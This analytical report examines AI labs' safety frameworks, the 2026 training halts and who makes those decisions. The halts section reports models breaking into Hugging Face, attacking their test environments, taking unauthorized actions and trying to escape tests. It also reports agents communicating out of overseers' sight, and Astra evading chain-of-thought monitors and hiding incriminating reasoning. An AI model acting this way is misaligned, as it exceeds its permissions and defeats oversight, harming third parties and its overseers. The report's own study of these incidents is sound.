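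Companies were about as likely to mention a weakened commitment in some form as a strengthened one. By the lenient measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. But companies were vaguer about the direction of the change when they had weakened a commitment.

A more basic problem is that language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass, including on Anthropic's own policies. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and sampled the rest. Later runs by Claude models disagreed with Zhu on 249 rows, which Zhu re-examined. The remaining checks also used Claude models. Zhu settled the disagreements, having written the coding rules and knowing the hypothesis. These checks show that the rules can be applied fairly consistently, but people might apply them differently.

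The coders agreed least on whether a company had announced a change. Two further Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. As Zhu rechecked the codes, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The 30% figure should therefore carry less weight than the 64%.

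The rates also depend on the unit of counting. A company that describes its changes section by section does badly when Zhu counts individual commitments. Counting by section lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Even on that most favorable count, someone who relied on the companies' accounts would entirely miss the changes in a fifth of the altered sections. Zhu had no comparable figures from other industries, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually bad at reporting their changes.

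### Lost numbers and weaker verbs

A few words can matter in ways the counts do not measure. One of DeepMind's thresholds for automated AI research used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025, DeepMind changed this to a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

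DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the refinements were meant to separate routine concerns from the most serious threats. But removing a number from a threshold seems to make it less precise. Removing "can" may matter even more, because a model that could double the pace of research no longer meets the threshold until someone has used it for that purpose.

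In DeepMind's defense, the number was only an example, and the pace of AI progress is hard to measure. But Anthropic kept a factor of 2 in its own threshold, so METR could calculate how close Anthropic had come to it. Under DeepMind's new wording, an outsider with the same kind of data could not make that calculation.

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". In the 2025 version, according to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI works with outside evaluators of its safeguards if it considers this necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available". None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this change. Outside experts still reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss that summer. But if OpenAI refused a government agency access to a future model, the agency could no longer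 cite the 2023 commitment.

xAI made a similar change across much of its framework. Stelling and colleagues compared its versions of February and August 2025 and found that "would" had often become "may". In February, xAI committed to having outside teams attack its safeguards. In August, it said only that it "may" give vetted teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify".

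The February text was a draft, which is a partial excuse, and Zhu found ten changes in the August version that strengthened the policy, along with seventeen that weakened it. But xAI never explained any of these changes. In June 2026, it also replaced its numerical limit on the MASK honesty test, which outsiders could check, with a general judgment about whether each risk is acceptable.

### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

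Even a fully disclosed change can look suspicious. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is supposed to protect model weights from most thieves, including criminal groups and the company's employees. Version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in March 2025, said the company would control "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

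On May 14, Anthropic narrowed the standard to "basic" insider risk, meaning theft by employees without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, now counted as a "sophisticated" insider and fell outside the standard. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic gave its reasons in its changelog. The threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns the danger from large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model. Anthropic thought a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this, and that the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the weights made little difference. For its lower threshold on automated AI research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require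 theft either.

The argument about weapons is reasonable but incomplete, because someone might steal a valuable model for commercial reasons and then let it spread. The standard still covers criminal hackers, but they often break in by taking over an employee's account, so it is hard to protect against them while leaving out the employees with the most useful accounts. Anthropic did not say how many employees it left out, and without that number outsiders cannot tell how much security it gave up.

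Anthropic disclosed the change in full, publishing a redline and stating both the old exclusion and the new one. However, it called the change a "minor revision", and its summary does not explain who counts as a "sophisticated" insider. A footnote shows that the term covered any employee who could request access. Someone who read only the summary would probably picture an unusually skilled thief and could misjudge the size of the change.

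Given the timing, readers may suspect that Anthropic lowered the standard because it could not meet it. A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic noticed problems with the standard when it first implemented it, as companies often do. Anthropic says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it began that work before any of its models needed it. Anthropic could have settled the matter by stating in the changelog whether its controls would also have met the March wording.

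Anthropic later seems to have reversed course. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the 2026 rewrite as requiring protection against insider threats, and welcomes it.

### Learning or weakening?

Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening when a company does not explain its changes. They add that a company may simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice. They cite Anthropic's extensive reasoning for Version 3.0 as evidence that companies can explain their changes.

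The direction of the changes is weak evidence about whether they are honest corrections. If the early rules were guesses, about as many should have been too strict as too lax, and companies would have loosened roughly half of them. Zhu's 75% is well above that. But the first rules may also have been too ambitious or too detailed, like Anthropic's sixfold margin, in which case honest corrections would mostly loosen them.

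Omissions from a changelog do not establish motive either. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organizations. One is that people who write a changelog record the changes they set out to make and overlook the rest. They would then leave out many changes, but weakenings no more often than strengthenings. The other explanation, that organizations tend to display what looks good, fits the pattern better. Zhu still does not infer intent, because the people writing the changelog may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they designed.

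By the strict measure, the companies also failed to announce about half of the changes that strengthened their policies. A company trying to deceive the public would have no reason to hide those changes, so much of the silence is probably due to carelessness. It still harms readers, because anyone who checks a company against its current text will not know what the company used to promise.

A better way to tell learning from weakening is to ask whether the new rule still serves the old rule's purpose. In 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a duty to make the case that a model was well below the danger level. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks as well as exaggerate known ones. This looks like learning, because the new duty could be stricter than the old one. xAI's change from "would" to "may" does not look like learning, because xAI did not say what it had learned or replace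 the commitment with anything.

Another useful question is whether the company would have made the change if none of its models had been near the threshold. A company could settle this in advance by keeping the old rule for any model already in training or testing and applying the new rule only to later ones. Anthropic would then have had to protect Claude Opus 4 under the March standard or say publicly that it could not. Zhu proposes a simpler duty, that companies list every material change and its direction. This goes further than the justifications California law now requires.

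## Halts in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work more than once on models they wanted to sell. A company that invoked safety only when it was convenient would hardly ever do this. The halts had different causes, and the companies lost much more from some than from others.

| Company and activity | Trigger | Length | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, July | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
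| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | The intrusion, then early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Until August 28 | OpenAI restarted it, but kept some smaller runs on hold |
| OpenAI: work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | A possible "Critical" rating, August 7 | Different for each task | Tasks could resume once they met the rules |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns, September | Release cancelled | A successor was in use by late November |
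| Anthropic: training of unreleased models | Its models' unauthorized actions, July | Several weeks | Over by early September |
| Anthropic: first-stage training of its next model | No incident; Anthropic wanted better security and alignment | At least six weeks | Anthropic may extend it in January |

### OpenAI's first pause

In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened the security of its research systems. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

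OpenAI has permanently expanded its monitoring to cover far more of its internal work, and it estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. When an activity triggers one of the most serious alerts, staff are now also expected to pause it if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule is a better if-then commitment than most in the published frameworks, because it has a time limit and the work stops when nobody is sure.

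OpenAI had earlier chances to stop. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that monitor OpenAI's restructuring, traces them using details the company released. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its security tests three days later, before the intrusion. OpenAI therefore halted its work only after the damage, although the staff who saw the warning signs may not have understood how serious they were.

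OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion, but the test was internal and used unreleased models. Most promises companies make about dangerous models concern their release.

### Did the framework require a full halt?

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

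Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new security requirements and continued the others. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as the slowdown the framework required, but the framework requires a halt.

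OpenAI can argue that it had already specified the safeguards. Its August 7 announcement listed measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights, so on this reading the compulsory halt lasted less than a day. OpenAI also had a separate duty to make the risks of development sufficiently small, and pausing the least secure work was a reasonable way to do that.

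The second defense is that the clause applied only once OpenAI had confirmed the rating. OpenAI did so on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), and in the same post judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. On this reading, the clause did not require a halt of any length.

A stricter reader could answer that a list of measures is not a standard. An appendix to the framework describes what safeguards at the "High" level might look like, but the framework has nothing similar for the Critical level. OpenAI had planned to fill this gap, writing in 2025 that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". According to Not For Private Gain, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the framework had not changed since April 2025. OpenAI had said on August 18 that it would "evolve" the framework, but it did not do so before the rating. Because OpenAI had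 written only that it expected to make the update, it missed its forecast but did not quite break a promise.

Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need". OpenAI chose the safeguards, applied them and found them sufficient within 25 days, with a product waiting. The company could fairly reply that nobody in April 2025 knew exactly which controls Astra would need, but if it had written the standard earlier, outsiders could have checked the decision against it.

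OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a preliminary result and announcing it within a day. "Cannot rule out" is a much lower bar than "has reached", so a company looking for a convenient interpretation could have waited for more tests.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got it first, with paying customers and developers to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

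The evidence that Astra was dangerous is fairly strong. In tests by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI ran the tests itself, but it had little to gain from exaggerating, because the rating obliged it to adopt stronger safeguards.

The evidence that the safeguards were good enough is more mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face intrusion, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never tried one.

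A score of zero is encouraging but doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 such tests in a row. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. On September 9, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledging that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

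One safeguard, OpenAI's monitoring of a model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it acts), had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, disclosed that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI pointed out that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke fewer safety rules overall.

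This is awkward because two weeks earlier OpenAI had named monitoring as one of the three safeguards its approach relies on. The company may have been right that better alignment and security made up for the weaker monitor. But the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so OpenAI could accept weaker monitoring without breaching any stated limit.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

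Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (September 28).

OpenAI publicly treated a model's narrow miss as a failure, which may be the best single piece of evidence against the view that safety standards serve only a company's convenience. A company that judges its own models is most tempted to be lenient when one narrowly misses, because it can easily find a reason to pass it.

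The sacrifice was limited, though. OpenAI had started selling GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it gave up only an improvement to its best product. By late November, people outside the company were using a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap was at most about two months.

What changed between the two versions matters more than the length of that gap. If OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 and fixed it in GPT-6.2, the standard worked as intended. If OpenAI instead relaxed the standard and GPT-6.2 had the same fault, the cancellation achieved little. It would also help to know whether GPT-6 Astra, with its weaker monitoring, had met the same standard that GPT-6.1 failed.

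### Anthropic's summer pause and Model 2

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents of model misbehavior that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model still believed it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

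During this period Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test. It had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all. This began well before the incidents, so it was not simply a reaction to bad publicity.

Outsiders learned of the pause only afterward, and some had drawn the wrong conclusion in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August that the company was not slowing development broadly. One analyst told Axios that if every leading company except Anthropic slowed down, Anthropic would probably reach AGI first. Anthropic may already have paused some of its training by then, which would be consistent with the report that it was not slowing down broadly.

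The same Axios report described an internal model that Anthropic called Model 2 and did not plan to release, although it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. This was probably not another halt. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to sell them. By contrast, it had cited Mythos Preview's hacking abilities as its reason for not selling that model.

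Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work, so keeping it private did not remove the risks of internal use. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. If tests can't detect improvements, a company that has promised to stop at a given level of ability may be unable to tell when a model has reached it.

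### What Anthropic postponed in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

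Some headlines misleadingly described this as a pause in releasing models. Anthropic did not withdraw anything it was selling, and the postponed model did not exist yet. That model will presumably be released later as a result, but not necessarily by six weeks, because Anthropic may recover some of the delay if it uses the time for alignment work that it would otherwise have done after pretraining. Nolan reports that the company, which will decide for itself what counts as satisfactory progress on safety and security, could extend the pause if it is not satisfied by January.

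Amodei announced the delay in the second of two essays about slowing down. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of AI, and the US would seek an agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and has since begun working with such evaluators.

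Amodei's argument for slowing down starts from the claim that the danger of AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and contain their models, and so is not a fixed probability. Careful work takes time, so a developer can make AI safer by going more slowly even if it never stops. This is a sensible argument for some delay, but it doesn't establish how long the delay should be. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good execution and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If these measures cannot do so, a six-week delay is far too short.

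In the second essay, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and audits as well as the speed limit on AI self-improvement. The limit would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days according to Nolan, before a company could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants the law to impose. The difference is understandable if rivals do not have to wait, but it suggests how much Anthropic is prepared to give up on its own.

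### What the halts cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay to its next release would use up about half that lead. That would be a real commercial loss, though a smaller one if Anthropic later recovered some of the time, and existing customers could keep using its current models.

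The summer pauses probably set OpenAI and Anthropic back less relative to each other because they happened at around the same time. If OpenAI stopped for two weeks and Anthropic for three, OpenAI would gain only a week on Anthropic. Both would lose more ground to companies that did not pause. A company can therefore expect to lose less ground by halting if it thinks its main rival will stop too, even if they have no agreement.

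Continuing after the July incidents could also have had legal or regulatory consequences. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police, and OpenAI had safety agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The US government had already shown in June that it could force Anthropic to switch off its newest models. A company might choose a short pause to avoid having a longer one imposed on it. The summer pauses are therefore weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 or the November delay.

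Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. Critics can reasonably question whether the halt was a sacrifice if it made shareholders richer, but the reason for the rise is unclear. Nolan notes that rumors had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Investors may have been buying because they thought the company's models were extraordinarily capable, whatever they thought of the delay. They could also infer from a delay to make a model safer that the company expected the model to be powerful.

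Anthropic's expectations when it made the decision matter more than what happened to the shares. A company will delay even a harmless model if it expects to gain more in reputation than it loses to rivals. Anthropic could not have been sure that new shareholders would welcome a delay, so the hope of a better reputation probably does not explain its decision, but nobody outside the company can rule it out.

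Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of others. These transfers may be better evidence of its intentions than the six-week delay, because they take scarce staff away from the work that keeps Anthropic competitive, and some of those staff will not return when the delay ends.

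### Pressure from staff

Employees of the companies are best placed to judge whether these halts were necessary, and many had been asking for a slower pace. After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of frontier AI if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. According to Nolan, some people in the industry thought the summer pauses were a direct result of the letter.

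On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

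OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic announced its delay six days later.

The report relies on insiders, and "many" could mean anything from dozens of people to most of the staff. Still, it makes a purely commercial explanation of the November delay less plausible, because employees with access to the models had safety concerns before the announcement. It also suggests another self-interested motive, since a halt can keep worried researchers from leaving. That would be a good reason to stop if the staff are right about the danger.

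### Too short, or too convenient?

Several critics welcomed the halts but thought them inadequate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step. He wanted predictable, verifiable limits on pace across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a possible success for the open letter but hoped that next time the companies would act before losing control of anything.

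Anthropic's November delay partly meets Roon's objection, since Amodei said no incident had caused it. It does not meet Adler's, because no rule required Anthropic to stop and nothing obliges it to do so again in similar circumstances. The same is largely true of the summer pauses. Only OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August clearly followed from a clause the company had already published, and even then OpenAI did less than the most natural reading of that clause required. The halts are therefore better evidence that the companies will sometimes stop than that their written commitments make them stop.

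Other critics wanted more than a delay. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If these critics are right, the delay mostly postpones the danger, because Anthropic still intends to train the model.

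The suspicion that the halts were self-serving is harder to assess. Nolan observed in September that the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most careful about safety without losing customers, and both were reportedly preparing to go public. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it does not, and that sometimes it has no choice, for reasons that are not obvious.

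A delay to pretraining is especially easy to exaggerate, because only insiders have seen the original schedule. If Anthropic's computing clusters had not been ready, for example, it could have presented the same six weeks as a precaution. There is no sign that it did, and the transfer of staff suggests that it did not. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for when it would otherwise have begun training its next model, whereas they could easily see that GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's plans could check the intended start date.

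## Who decides that the condition is met

Company leaders decided when to begin and end most of the halts of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published rules about who makes such decisions. The rules differ most in whether anyone outside management can reject a decision.

### The deciders on paper

Under the policy that Anthropic adopted in July 2026, its own experts assess its models and draft a risk report, which other staff check for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and make "the ultimate determination" about any development or release that follows from it. The chief executive and Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, are both co-founders, so they have a large stake in the company's success.

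The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about the decision after the two executives have made it. The Trust's members choose some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial interest in the company.

Anthropic makes one exception, requiring both the board and the Trust to approve the report if an argument about marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. The stronger check makes sense here because a company with careless rivals can use such an argument to justify almost anything.

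But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so the two executives can probably decide for themselves whether they need anyone else's consent. Anthropic avoided this problem elsewhere in the same document. It must get an outside review of a report on highly capable models if the report omits too much for a reader to assess its conclusions, and the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare that it does. Letting any of the four declare that a marginal risk argument played a major role would also work.

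The board and the Trust would also vote on a report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, not on a particular model. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not mention a vote on the analysis.

The Trust gained some power in April 2026, when Anthropic allowed it to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Staff provide another check, since they can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and not only to the Responsible Scaling Officer. However, since July Anthropic has had to show the complete risk report to only 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

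At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations, and Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to comply with new laws. According to Not For Private Gain, this document leaves out the group's responsibility for these judgments.

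The nonprofit that controls OpenAI can overrule Altman through its Safety and Security Committee. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they required it to keep this committee. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes the committee's main power, to require safeguards and even halt a release "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Formally, this is the strongest veto at any of the three companies, since the committee does not have to show that a trigger has occurred. A September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published apparently sets out the full extent of the committee's powers.

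OpenAI's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security matters. This rule addresses the conflict of interest directly, but in September 2026 nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the board of the company it oversees, so they had to apply the rule in both roles. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, such as running a company that buys its models. The nonprofit also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A committee that answers to the nonprofit therefore still has an interest in the company's growth, even though it is free of shareholders' demands.

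Google DeepMind's rules are the vaguest. Under its February 2025 framework, staff draw up a response plan when a model reaches a dangerous threshold, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve it. DeepMind lists three internal councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so a reader cannot tell which of them must approve the plan.

| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Who else can refuse | Who is only informed |
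|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Board and Trust in other cases |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | State attorneys general, at regular meetings |
| Google DeepMind | Internal staff | One or more internal councils | Nobody named | Governments, in some serious cases |

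A board that can otherwise only receive information can still dismiss the chief executive, but that is too drastic to be of much use for delaying a release by two weeks. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. It reinstated him within days, after an outcry from staff and investors, and directors who had voted against him left.

### The Deployment Safety Board

A company can also set up a body capable of making the decision and then not consult it. OpenAI and Microsoft created the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that reached one had to go through a review before its first release or a later deployment. The companies put GPT-4 and several other models through this review.

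In the spring of 2026, witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* testified about releases that had bypassed the board or nearly done so. In one case, Microsoft had offered a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the model had not posed a large risk but that the company needed reliable processes before the technology became more powerful. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the episode as one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman.

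The other dispute was about what Altman told his own staff. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified by video that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she called this false. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026), she had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

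Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released a model, probably GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits, about this. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. His answer assumed that Molo's account was true. The jury never decided whether it was, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

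Murati's testimony deserves considerable weight because she gave it under oath and had checked Altman's statement with the lawyer best placed to know, though she also runs a company that competes with OpenAI. Altman might have misunderstood the lawyers. Skipping the review was also defensible, since GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper successor to a model the board had already examined, and someone could honestly have thought a second review would add little.

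In both cases, the model was released, or might have been, because someone other than the safety board decided that the board did not need to review it, not because the board made a bad decision. A company can prevent this by sending every release to the board or by letting only the board waive its review. OpenAI and Microsoft's system shared a weakness with many frameworks. A review began only when a model crossed a threshold, and people who wanted to release the model could influence the decision about whether it had.

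The directors could hardly correct such mistakes without knowing about them. Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until the dispute over Altman, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board being poorly informed. Lopatto (2026) quotes her remark that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so nobody has a clear-cut way to test whether they are safe. If she is right, it matters even more who decides, because test results will often not settle whether a model is safe.

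### Two formal delays

The Safety and Security Committee has at least used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is the only director who sits solely on the nonprofit's board. He testified on May 12, 2026, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had asked for more information before its final review many other times, which also caused delays, and that the company had not resisted when the committee used its authority.

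This is the best public evidence that a body other than management has slowed a release at a leading AI company, but it is thin. Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it caught serious problems or asked for missing paperwork.

The number of formal requests is also hard to interpret. Two requests could mean that the committee almost always agrees with the company, or that the threat of a request is usually enough. In Lohmann's account of central banks, the government rarely needs to dismiss the banker, because the banker gives way first. OpenAI's staff may similarly fix or postpone a doubtful model before it reaches Kolter. A count of requests would then miss the committee's main effect.

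However, the committee can act only on what it knows, and it has few people to gather information. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they work for the company that the committee oversees. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff of its own to help the committee's part-time members. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization.

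Before the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had been communicating through an improvised message board since May, and a team at the company had noticed some of this without understanding its significance. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation. It has not said whether anyone told the committee about these warning signs while it could still have stopped the tests.

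Employees can sometimes tell outsiders what a committee does not know, but they take a risk when they do. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. They accused the company of removing them because it put corporate interests before safety, while OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" (Denver 7, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee who discloses a danger may also disclose secrets the company is entitled to keep. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, the laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

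### Relaxing the restrictions on ChatGPT

All these bodies deal mainly with catastrophic risks and the release of new models. A company can make a decision that affects far more people without involving any of these bodies. On October 14, 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would "safely relax" most of the restrictions it had placed on ChatGPT to protect users with mental health problems. OpenAI had become stricter that year after reports of users in crisis and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Altman said the company had since mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. It would also allow erotica for age-verified adults from December.

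Altman reasonably complained that the restrictions made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for the many users without mental health problems, and he said OpenAI would continue to treat users in a crisis differently. But he gave no figures, and OpenAI had not said beforehand how far the problems would have to shrink before it relaxed the restrictions. The Preparedness Framework does not cover mental health, so the Safety Advisory Group had no defined role in the decision.

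Two weeks later, Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, replied in an essay for The New York Times. He argued that people deserved more than the company's word that it had fixed the problems, and challenged OpenAI to "prove it". He wanted the company to publish figures on users' mental health regularly, perhaps every quarter, as other technology companies do for some kinds of harmful content.

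The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Adler welcomed the disclosure but objected that OpenAI had not compared the figures with those from earlier months, so nobody could tell whether the problem had shrunk.

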